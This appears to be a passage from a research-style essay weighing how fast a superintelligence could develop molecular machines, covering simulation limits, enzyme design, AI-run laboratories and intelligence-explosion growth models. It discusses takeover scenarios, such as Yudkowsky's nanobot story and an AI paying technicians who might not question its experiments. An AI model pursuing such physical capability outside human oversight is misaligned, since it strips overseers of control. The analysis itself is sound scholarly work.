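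DFT has a different weakness. In principle it is exact, but nobody knows the exact formula for one of its terms, the *exchange-correlation functional*. That term makes up only a small percentage of the energy, yet *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) notes that DFT's accuracy varies widely with the formula chosen for it. Chemists have searched for a generally accurate formula for over 60 years, according to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), which introduces a formula learned by a neural network. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026), which adds that learned formula to a widely used program, still describes the functional as DFT's main "uncontrolled approximation", meaning that chemists can't reduce its error just by running the computer for longer.

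For the carbon transfers in Ottawa, one calculation favoured the wrong bond by only about 1.4 kilocalories per mole, and someone who trusted it might have rejected a good tool.

Better mathematics does reduce the computation needed. Some versions of coupled cluster ignore weak links between distant electrons, and they handle hundreds of atoms with nearly the accuracy of CCSD(T). *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation* (2025) reports that neural networks can keep chemical accuracy with computation that grows as about N⁵·². Doubling the number of electrons then multiplies the computation by about 37, compared with 128 for CCSD(T). A superintelligence would presumably find more such methods, and nobody knows how good they could get. However, Drexler's arm has about four million atoms, so even a much better method would have to model its reacting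 tip in detail and the rest roughly.

### Proteins and the limits of the cost argument

Protein folding is the best evidence that a system can sometimes predict a physical result without simulating it exactly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many weak forces between its atoms and the surrounding water determine that shape. Calculating the whole process from the physics would take a huge amount of computation. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, instead predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, using patterns learned from known structures.

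Yudkowsky uses this history in his reply to *Making Nanobots*. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, yet AlphaFold, which is far short of superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of proteins in general. He thinks the reasoning used against nanotechnology would also have led people to call AlphaFold impossible. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the amount of computation exact simulation needs, because another method may find the answer with less.

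AlphaFold made many new experiments unnecessary by learning from old ones. Laboratories had spent decades working out protein structures and placing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Nobody has a comparable archive of molecular gears or of reactions in which a tool places single atoms. A superintelligence might produce some of its own training data with accurate calculations on small groups of atoms, but those with strongly correlated electrons would take a great deal of computation.

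*Contra EY* also objected in 2022 that AlphaFold gave only one shape per protein and could not handle groups of proteins or the metals and small molecules that attach to them. Part of that objection is out of date, because enzyme designers now use AlphaFold 3 to predict how a protein holds the molecule it is meant to act on.

### How often designed enzymes work

Designing a new protein that does a job is harder than predicting the shape of an existing one. Enzymes are a useful test because they carry out chemical reactions, as the tools in a molecular factory would have to. In *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?*, Zhang, Zhang and Deng (2026) collect results from several recent attempts to design hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules.

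In the most successful of these, the designers used RFdiffusion3, an AI program that generates protein structures, to make 130,000 protein backbones. They filtered the designs in three rounds and tested 190 in the laboratory, where 18 per cent worked as enzymes that could repeat the reaction, compared with 1 to 2 per cent in earlier attempts. For another kind of hydrolase, the share of active designs rose from 1.6 to 5.2 per cent in the round with an added filter for how well the active site held its shape.

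A third group designed zinc-containing hydrolases. It chose 192 designs from several hundred thousand sequences, and 16 of them, about 8 per cent, worked well enough for the group to measure and report their efficiency. Some of the rest may be weak enzymes, since nobody confirmed that all of them were inactive.

These results are impressive for a field in which a success rate of 1 per cent was normal, but they are far from one-shot design. If each design has an 18 per cent chance of working, five new enzymes would all work on the first try only about once in 5,000 attempts. Ordering 20 versions of each enzyme raises the chance of getting at least one working version of all five to about 91 per cent, as long as the versions succeed or fail independently.

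So a designer who can't predict what will work may still succeed with a single large order. Someone would then have to find the good versions, unless the bad ones could stay in the mixture without doing harm. It is also doubtful that the designs succeed or fail independently. Ten of the 16 successful zinc enzymes came from two of the 136 groups of similar designs, so an unlucky designer could order many versions that all shared the same flaw. Even with five working enzymes, most of the work of building a factory whose parts fit together would remain.

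Zhang and colleagues also tested how well 33 filters, each a measure that designers can calculate from a structure, distinguish working enzymes from inactive ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. When they compared 21 natural enzymes with inactive forms of the same enzymes, the best measure scored 0.61. That is no better than chance, because the best score was typically 0.63 when they shuffled the labels at random. A measure of strain inside the amino acids scored 0.80 on the 192 zinc designs, but no measure did well on every test.

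These figures leave a lot of room for improvement. A superintelligence with a filter that could detect working enzymes might have a far higher success rate, and no known law fixes the maximum. But it would first have to learn what distinguishes working enzymes from those that fail, and designers can't yet reliably tell this from a predicted structure.

### Avoiding what nobody can calculate

In his reply to the nanobots post, Yudkowsky also argues that a designer can choose which problems to solve. Natural proteins fold in complicated ways because evolution didn't require their folding to be predictable. A superintelligence could pick unusual proteins that fold along especially predictable paths. Another commenter adds that working designs often don't depend on the finest details, and that an AI could include spare mechanisms and generous margins, as engineers do when they make a bridge stronger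 than it needs to be.

The commenter supports this with a passage from Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*. Drexler observes that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. But he also says that engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel, or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than calculating it. Their safety margins depend on measurements, which don't yet exist for most of the parts a molecular factory would use.

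The zinc enzymes allow a rough test of the argument. Of the 192 designs, 171 (89 per cent) could be made as soluble protein, but only 8 per cent had a measured efficiency as enzymes. This suggests that a designer can expect to succeed at the first attempt if cells only have to make the protein and it only has to stay dissolved, but not if it has to catalyse a reaction, which depends on the exact positions of a few atoms. A factory would need tools that carry out reactions as well as frames and casings, which have wide margins for error.

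A third commenter suggests saving the expensive simulations for a small set of building blocks. Once the AI understood each block, it could design large machines without simulating every atom, just as engineers design circuits without recalculating the physics of every transistor. This would work if the blocks affected one another only where they were meant to touch. Drexler's stiff machines come closer to meeting that condition than soft proteins do, but the first factory in Yudkowsky's story is made of proteins.

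### Simulators also need data

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a broader case against relying on simulation in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He is answering a reader who thought AI could master the physical world as it mastered chess, by practising against itself in a simulation. Lee points out that a chess program practises the real game, whereas driving a simulated car is easier than driving a real one.

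His example is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company. By 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulator was good because the company could check it against the real miles. It was much less useful in situations such as a police officer directing traffic, since predicting the officer's behaviour would require simulating a human brain.

Lee also considers rockets, which contain no people to predict. Nobody can simulate a whole rocket atom by atom, so the programmer has to decide what to leave out. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but a programmer who didn't know that might leave it out, and the simulation would miss the problem. Choosing the right details requires knowing how rockets fail, and people learned much of that from real failures.

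Yudkowsky and Soares mention robots that learned to move partly or entirely in simulation, and Lee agrees that simulation can be enough for simple mechanical tasks. His argument is most convincing for large machines and anything involving people. It is less convincing for single molecules, because every carbon-12 atom is identical and the Schrödinger equation covers how a small group of atoms can react. A programmer simulating only a few dozen atoms doesn't have to guess which effects to include. With thousands of molecules in water, the programmer has to leave some effects out and, as Lee argues, guess which ones matter.

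### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei asks how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. This question is more general than whether a superintelligence would need experiments. He proposes studying these *marginal returns to intelligence* the way economists study how much an extra worker or machine adds to production while everything else stays fixed. For example, more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes.

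A simple formula shows why the answer varies. If a project takes E years of waiting for experiments and H years of thinking, and an AI system thinks s times as fast as people, the total time is

T = E + H/s

Suppose a project needs two years of experiments (E) and eight years of human thinking (H). An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about three days, but the project would still take two years. Thinking a million times as fast would save only about three more days. To shorten the project further, the AI would have to reduce E by running fewer or shorter experiments, or by running them at the same time.

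Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and hardware arrives at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theories outnumber the results that could decide between them
- complexity that no one can untangle, including chaos
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

He thinks most of these limits loosen with time. A clever biologist might replace a long animal experiment with a quick one on cells, and physicists could build a larger particle accelerator. Intelligence would therefore have much less effect in the first months than over decades.

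He roughly estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, accounts for perhaps more than half of all progress in biology. He believes many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This is a guess by someone whose company sells AI, but it is much more modest than the one-shot claim. Even if every part of a 30-year development went ten times faster, it would still take three years.

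In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter thinks Amodei is too cautious. The commenter argues that if physics permits nanotechnology, AI systems would probably develop it fairly quickly and then use it to run experiments much faster. But nanotechnology can't speed up the experiments needed to develop it. The commenter also suggests using humanlike robots, which is a better idea because they might speed up laboratory work at least tenfold without requiring any new chemistry.

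People have already shortened experiments in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project. Better methods and equipment helped it map most of the genome in its last two years and finish two years ahead of its 15-year schedule. This is good evidence that clever people can greatly reduce E. But the project still took 13 years, and the researchers had to try out the better methods in real laboratories.

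### Limits on any intelligence

Some limits would remain however clever the system became. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds: fundamental physics, real time, the manipulation of matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. They say we can't tell from the list whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as simulate a whole human brain, partly because some of the limits are absolute but far from being reached, while others apply only to the hardest cases.

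Physics sets absolute limits on computation. No signal travels faster than light, and a given region of space can hold only a limited amount of information. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at that minimum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as reference points far beyond current hardware. They rule out infinite intelligence but hardly restrict the next few generations of computers.

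Time, matter and missing information impose practical limits much sooner. If nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, an experiment on it has to run at its natural speed. Building things takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce with finite space or finite energy. No measurement is perfectly precise, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that nobody has recorded, such as which impurities are in a particular piece of silicon.

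The limits of logic are just as strict but easier to avoid. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But programmers can write programs simple enough that they can prove what will happen, much as Yudkowsky's superintelligence would choose proteins that fold predictably.

Computational complexity is the limit that can most often be avoided in practice. Computer scientists usually measure a problem's difficulty by its worst case, but Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing. Parts of the theory also rest on unproven assumptions. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that every method for solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially growing time in the worst case. But some problems are hard in nearly every case. A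 commenter on the nanobots post gives the example of Bitcoin mining, for which nobody knows a method much better than trying one number after another.

Some chemical systems are harder to simulate than others. The FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is a well-known example of a strongly correlated system, and researchers have often proposed simulating it on future quantum computers. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports that ordinary computers can simulate a model of it. A designer of molecular machines could avoid many hard cases by choosing simpler reactions, but nobody knows whether the reactions that are easy to calculate include all those that a self-copying factory would need.

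## AI systems that run laboratories and machines

An AI system that can't calculate whether a reaction or a machine will work has to test it. Software already chooses the experiments in some automated laboratories, and language models have recently begun to run them. These systems come closer than any other AI systems to developing technology with their own actuators, though people still do much of the work.

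### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software picks a recipe, robots make it, an instrument measures the product, and the software uses the result to pick the next recipe. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to Adam and Eve, two machines he helped develop that are both older than today's language models. Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes and, according to King, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Eve applied the same approach to finding drugs.

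Most of these laboratories choose experiments by *Bayesian optimisation*. A statistical model predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The software then looks for the recipe x with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f_best)]

Here f(x) is the unknown result and E is the average over the possible results under the model. Suppose the best yield so far is 50 per cent. A recipe certain to yield 51 per cent has an expected improvement of one point. A recipe equally likely to yield 40 or 60 per cent has an expected improvement of five points, because the lower yield counts as zero improvement and wastes only one experiment. The software therefore tries the riskier recipe first.

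The software in an automated laboratory can choose only among experiments that the equipment can do. The A-Lab, a well-known example, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds that computers have predicted. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the A-Lab's steps are fixed in advance and the software varies only the details.

In 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made dozens of new compounds. Critics led by the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave replied that the lab's automated analysis of X-ray measurements was unreliable, and that many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less neatly ordered than the computers had predicted. The critics could be right even if the robots followed every instruction correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, therefore recommends checking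 separately whether the instruments worked and whether the scientific conclusion is valid.

People also decide what these AI systems may do. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent operate an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals, to find which of 28 small reactions made the most of a certain dye. A researcher approved the method, the permitted samples and the number of measurements, and the software refused 12 requests that broke the rules. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. It got usable data from 26 of the 28 reactions and correctly flagged the other two as failures.

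### Language models as experimenters

A language model can choose the experiments instead of statistical software. In one project, researchers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks for six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside living cells. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) says this shows that an agent can keep such a project going over several rounds, but notes that the set-up was tailored to one task.

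*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent with Bayesian optimisation. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 attempts to match a target, which took about four hours. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, didn't know that the task involved colour. It saw only numbers and could write programs to analyse them.

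The agent matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. But each method ran only once on each target, and Bayesian optimisation chose its first 12 mixtures at random. The agent began by measuring an equal mixture and then each liquid alone, which works very well when the colours combine in a simple way. This approach might work less well with more ingredients and more complex interactions.

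Chemists at the University of Liverpool gave a language model a harder problem. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light, using recipes drawn from 25 ingredients. The model directed the first 23 batches of experiments. Starting from those results, a team of four chemists and the model then had 160 more experiments each, and the model also made a second, independent attempt. Afterwards the researchers made each of the three best recipes 15 times:

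| Who found the recipe | Hydrogen per hour (micromoles) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 126 | 8 |
| Language model, first run | 117 | 17 |
| Language model, second run | 103 | 15 |

The chemists beat both of the model's runs. Their lead of 9 over the first run has a standard error of about 5, based on 15 repeats of each recipe, so measurement noise could explain it. Their lead over the second run is too large for noise to explain. The experiment included only one human team and two runs of the model, so it can't show how often chemists would win.

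The model's mistakes are more informative than the scores. It treated the whole mass of a platinum salt as platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40 per cent of the salt. It proposed one batch identical to the previous one. Late in the first run, it failed to account for a recipe with more platinum having done better under the current test conditions, and it went back to an earlier recipe for the remaining batches. The researchers reran the last four batches with new instructions, but this didn't produce a better recipe. In the second run, a person had to restart the model's analysis in four of the ten batches.

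The model was also much better at using a key paper than at finding it. It used the paper in all 20 restarts when the researchers supplied it, but found the paper in only a quarter of the restarts when it had to search for itself.

An AI agent may not always learn much from its results either. Möller and colleagues cite an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results hardly changed how well an agent performed. That agent was apparently relying on what it already knew about chemistry. The food-colouring agent couldn't have done this, because nobody had told it what the numbers meant. Language models can therefore learn from new measurements in at least some set-ups. This ability would matter a great deal to an AI system developing molecular machines, because there is little existing knowledge about them.

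General skill at chemistry doesn't seem to reliably predict how well a model can improve a recipe round by round. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 language models on chemistry research tasks carried out in software. The model that was best at improving recipes this way came twelfth overall.

Combining the two methods is an obvious remedy. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026) found that such combinations beat Bayesian optimisation alone on two test problems, especially in the early rounds. Möller and colleagues use a language model to set up and supervise the statistical software. Their system raised a reaction's yield from 30 to 59 per cent in five days and 23 experiments, at a lower cost than a campaign directed by people. A technician still had to check that the right vials were in the right places.

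In another test, the same system tried to make a droplet meet a surface at an angle within one degree of 65 degrees. It noticed and corrected a faulty measurement, but got no closer than 67.8 degrees. It concluded that the target was probably out of reach with the chemicals available, and Möller and colleagues agreed. Better reasoning saved it from running more futile experiments, but it could not get another chemical.

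### Less thinking, same chemistry

The Liverpool study also allows a rough check on the idea that faster thinking can shorten only part of a project. The chemists spent 34.65 person-hours reviewing data and deciding what to try. Möller and colleagues compare this with about one hour of reasoning by the model, a roughly 35-fold reduction, but the model's experiments ran at only twice the rate.

The comparison is imperfect, because several chemists often worked at once and had evenings and weekends. But it fits the formula T = E + H/s, since most of the thinking time (H/s) was eliminated while the experiment time (E) remained.

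### A circuit board from one sentence

Chemistry robots usually change the amounts in a recipe but keep the procedure the same. A new machine part requires a new procedure, because its shape changes how the equipment has to make and test it. JARVIS, a system at the University of Georgia, deals with this problem for circuit boards.

A person asked JARVIS for a filter to remove the 60-hertz hum that mains electricity adds to signals. The agent decided the filter should reduce the hum by a factor of at least 100, and designed a circuit and a board. It then rehearsed the work in a *digital twin*, a simulation of its bench that it had built with a 3D scanner on its robot arm. The rehearsals exposed five defects before JARVIS had used any material, including a planned test that would have rejected a good board.

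After the person approved the plan, JARVIS printed the wiring in silver ink, added solder paste, placed the components and heated the board to melt the solder. It then tested the board with two instruments. This took 2 hours and 39 minutes without human action. The filter cut the hum to about 1/340 of its original strength. It also weakened some low-frequency signals that it should have passed unchanged, and the agent traced this to how the filter's output interacted with the equipment connected to it.

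This is a real achievement, especially since it was the experiment's first run and the agent fixed several faults by itself. But one successful board is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first run. Zhou and colleagues describe the system as closing the loop from design to learning. It designed an improved board and rehearsed building it, but they don't report that it built one, so it isn't known whether the lesson it took from the first board was right.

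The filter is also simple by the standards of modern electronics. JARVIS placed ready-made components on a board. A system that needed new computer chips would still depend on chip factories.

### A laboratory that adds to itself

The nearest present work to bootstrapping comes mainly from the University of Toronto. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, describe a system that starts with a scientific goal, works out which abilities the laboratory lacks and tries to develop them. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and, like JARVIS, rehearses in a digital twin. Bai and colleagues say it can start from anything between an empty room and a working self-driving laboratory. The physical demonstrations all began with equipment already in place, and the most ambitious projects took place only in simulation:

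| What the system did | Where |
|---|---|
| Prepared 96 samples to grow quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals), then sealed and measured them | Real laboratory |
| Loaded a plate of samples into an instrument designed for human hands | Real laboratory |
| Worked out how to run an existing flow-chemistry machine and did ten reactions on it | Real laboratory |
| Designed, printed and installed a holder for three vials | Real laboratory |
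| Arranged equipment inside a sealed glovebox | Simulation |
| Moved a rack of six vials between robot workstations | Simulation |
| Carried samples between floors of a building still under construction | Simulation |

The vial holder is the smallest item but the most relevant to bootstrapping, because the system identified a missing tool, made it and used it. A stirring device had an empty slot and no way to keep a vial upright. The system designed a holder to fit the slot, printed it in plastic on a 3D printer, and used a robot arm to lift it off the printer and press it into place. A second arm handed a vial to the first, which put it in the holder, and the device stirred it for 60 seconds.

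However, a vial holder doesn't help anyone make a better 3D printer the way lathes helped to make better lathes. Nothing else in the Toronto work helps to improve the tools used to make it either. The robot arms came from UFACTORY and Universal Robots, the cameras from Intel and the printer from Bambu Lab, and the system made no part of any of them.

The system accumulates skills, which is a weaker form of bootstrapping. When it works out how to do something, such as open a stiff instrument drawer, it saves the procedure as an ordinary program that runs without the language model unless something unexpected happens. These saved skills could make each new task easier than the last.

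How much human help an AI-run laboratory needs over time depends on how much easier each task makes the next. If every new task needed half as much human help as the one before, all later tasks together would need no more help than the first. If every task needed the same amount, the laboratory would always need its engineers. Bai and colleagues haven't measured how much easier the tasks become. They say the next step is to find out whether successive rounds improve the work and reduce the need for people.

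During the demonstrations, people mixed the starting solutions by hand, approved plans, and helped set how deep a needle should go into a vial, which the cameras alone couldn't show. AI agents within the system sometimes disagreed and kept repeating themselves until a person stepped in. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agent couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong.

Bai and colleagues think self-building laboratories would be most useful in places where engineers can't go with the equipment, including space. Bostrom's unopposed agent would need something similar at the end of each interstellar journey. It would also need to make robot arms, cameras and computer chips from local rock, which is much harder than assembling a laboratory from delivered equipment.

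### Robot hands and human hands

Robots in these laboratories are good at carrying things. In the Toronto laboratory, movements planned in simulation often worked immediately on the real arm when the robot only had to move an object from one place to another. Gripping an object or pushing it into a tight space was harder, because an error of a millimetre could ruin the attempt. The system had to practise these movements on the real robot, and some were possible only after the researchers added a sensor for force and twisting. The agent was also too slow to guide every movement during a chemical experiment, which is one reason it saved its skills as programs.

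Loose powders also cause problems. The Liverpool equipment delivered 99.6 per cent of its liquid doses accurately, but 28 per cent of its powder doses missed the intended amount by at least 0.2 milligrams, one step on the scale the researchers used. Better planning cannot undo a wrong dose, but the software can record the actual amount and take it into account, as the Liverpool model did.

These laboratories were prepared workplaces with known equipment. A robot that replaced human labour throughout industry would have to handle unfamiliar objects in untidy places reliably enough to mine ore, repair vehicles and assemble other robots. None of the laboratories attempted this or built a robot.

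Until more versatile robots exist, an AI system could have people do physical work for it, as in Yudkowsky's story of someone who mixes proteins on request. That works only if the person can carry out the instructions. Hong and colleagues tested something close to this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks. Some could use language models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The people with language models weren't significantly more likely to complete all the tasks.

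Good written advice from those models didn't quickly turn beginners into laboratory workers. Newer models might do better, especially if they could watch through a camera and correct mistakes immediately. An AI system with money could also avoid the problem by hiring trained technicians, who already have the manual skill but are more likely to ask what the experiment is for.

### From these systems to a superintelligence

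In these laboratories, present-day AI can run many steps of an experiment or a small manufacturing job without help. This is decent evidence that software can act on the physical world. It is much weaker evidence that an AI system could build everything it needs to operate without people, since people supplied the machines, the materials and the goal in every case.

The systems' failures are also a poor guide to what a superintelligence would fail at. A more capable system would presumably not confuse platinum with a platinum salt or forget its best recipe, and it might design a better powder dispenser. Delays would be harder to eliminate. The Toronto quantum dots took eight hours to grow, and a superintelligence would have to wait as long unless it found a faster recipe. It could order new sensors, chemicals and robot arms, but it would have to wait for suppliers to make and deliver them.

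## Growth models and expert forecasts of the pace

Cotra expects molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of superhuman AI taking over invention. Slow chemistry and late deliveries could matter on that schedule, though they would hardly matter to an AI system that had decades to develop a new technology.

As Epoch AI points out, this requires both that AI improves quickly and that the improved AI soon produces new machines. Researchers mostly model the two steps separately.

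### How fast AI could improve itself

Many models of AI progress include a *software feedback loop*. AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the loop speeds up if doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms, and fades otherwise. In a fading loop, for example, the first AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might improve its successor by only 50 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the chance that the loop speeds up at roughly even.

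The loop could also stall for lack of chips to run experiments on. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two models to the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers can substitute for computing power, so a growing AI workforce could keep making progress on the same chips. In their other model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, researchers and computing power complement each other, so extra researchers would soon be waiting for chips. The two models give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about experiments.

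Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics behind such models. Many of them use an equation like this:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the AI's capability, t is time, k is a constant and r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. Capability grows exponentially if r is 1 and reaches infinity in a finite time if r is greater than 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite capability, but the equation might describe a very abrupt rise until some limit stops it.

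The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real improvement happens in rounds. Ord calls the time each round takes the *generation time*. It may be seconds for rewriting the software around a model, months for designing a better training run, and decades for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds.

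Ord illustrates the difference with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, the computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, and 512 times as fast after five. Growth is still extremely rapid, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

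Ord does not find this very reassuring. Even a tenfold speedup in AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year, which he considers dangerous enough. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels nobody has reached.

### Three months per experiment

Ord's paper is about AI research, but a minimum time per round would also limit how fast machines can be developed. Suppose developing a molecular machine takes 40 experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Each experiment runs for three months, and people need another nine to interpret it and plan the next.

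| Speed of thinking | Time for 40 experiments |
|---|---|
| Human | 40 years |
| 10 times human | 13 years |
| 1,000 times human | 10 years and 11 days |
| Infinitely fast | 10 years |

Even an infinitely fast thinker could finish only eight of the 40 experiments in Cotra's two years. It could meet her deadline by cutting each experiment to about 18 days, or by learning five times as much from each, so that eight were enough. Running experiments at the same time would help only if it reduced the number of rounds.

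These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many rounds molecular manufacturing would take. Cotra's forecast looks reasonable if it takes five, but if it takes 500, faster thinking alone can't make the forecast come true.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast the pace of technological progress in more detail. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold and their efficiency tenfold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once AI systems supply as much research effort as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than before.

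To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

g = αS^λA^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is the research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses λ = 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so 100 times the effort makes progress only about 30 times faster. It uses β = 2.4 because ideas become harder to find as technology advances. By one estimate, the effective number of researchers in the world grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

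If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, the equation gives technological growth of 1.25 per cent a year. Making progress ten times as fast takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort, followed by growth of 40 per cent a year to keep up with the harder problems. Over ten years, effort rises about 620-fold in total, which would produce a century of progress. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million times over the decade, which would produce more than 300 years of progress.

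A "century" here means the productivity growth of 100 years at 1.25 per cent a year, which multiplies what an economy can produce from the same labour and capital by about 3.5. This is an average across fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could supply enough progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. That makes their forecast more plausible but poor evidence for Cotra's, because molecular nanotechnology would need progress in laboratory chemistry, which could be one of the slow fields. Also, at ten times the normal speed, the year or two she forecasts would contain only 10 to 20 years of ordinary progress.

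MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress. One version of the model gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical work and equipment 0.3, because about 70 per cent of research spending goes on labour. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the immediate increase in thinking has to be 3.7 times larger. But this formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. It implies that a laboratory with one microscope could make progress at any speed, which can't be right if every experiment takes three months.

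MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with a less favourable model, in which progress rises with the logarithm of effort. At today's level, a small increase in effort has the same effect in both models. But if we ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, ten million times the effort makes progress about 180,000 times as fast in the original model and only about 13 times as fast in Trammell's. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with his model the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear". Historical data can't show which model is right at that scale, because research effort has grown only about 20-fold in 90 years.

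They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they expect more thinking to reduce the need for experiments, and AI systems could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments. People, and later robots, could run many more experiments in parallel. These are good reasons to expect a large speed-up, but we can't work out from them how many rounds of testing a particular machine would need.

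### How fast factories could double

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to an *industrial explosion*. Today, adding machines to an economy brings less and less benefit unless there are also more people to operate them. If robots could do almost all the work, they could build more robots, mines, power plants and chip factories, and the number of human workers would no longer limit growth.

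They estimate that output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how fast manufacturers build factories and robots today. They also look at living things that copy themselves, and infer that the fastest growth might be a doubling in weeks or days. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data from American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy would double in about a year.

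All these estimates count time from when the robots are ready. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they thought robots were improving quickly. They expected a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and MacAskill, puts molecular manufacturing in the last of three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then run machines that copy themselves without people, and finally reach atomically precise manufacturing. A small laboratory might instead develop molecular machines before robots had taken over the economy. In that case, experiments would be the main source of delay, and fast-growing factories would do little to shorten them.

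Cotra's spacecraft would need the factories more. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes, at 80 per cent of the speed of light, has about 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, equal to about 19 months of the world's present energy use. If Binder is right and the energy supply grows as fast as the rest of the economy, the supply would quadruple in two years. Launching one probe would still take almost five months of the world's energy, even with no losses. A one-gram craft would need only one 15-millionth of that energy, but it would weigh far less than even the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, and it would have no way to stop.

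### What surveys have asked

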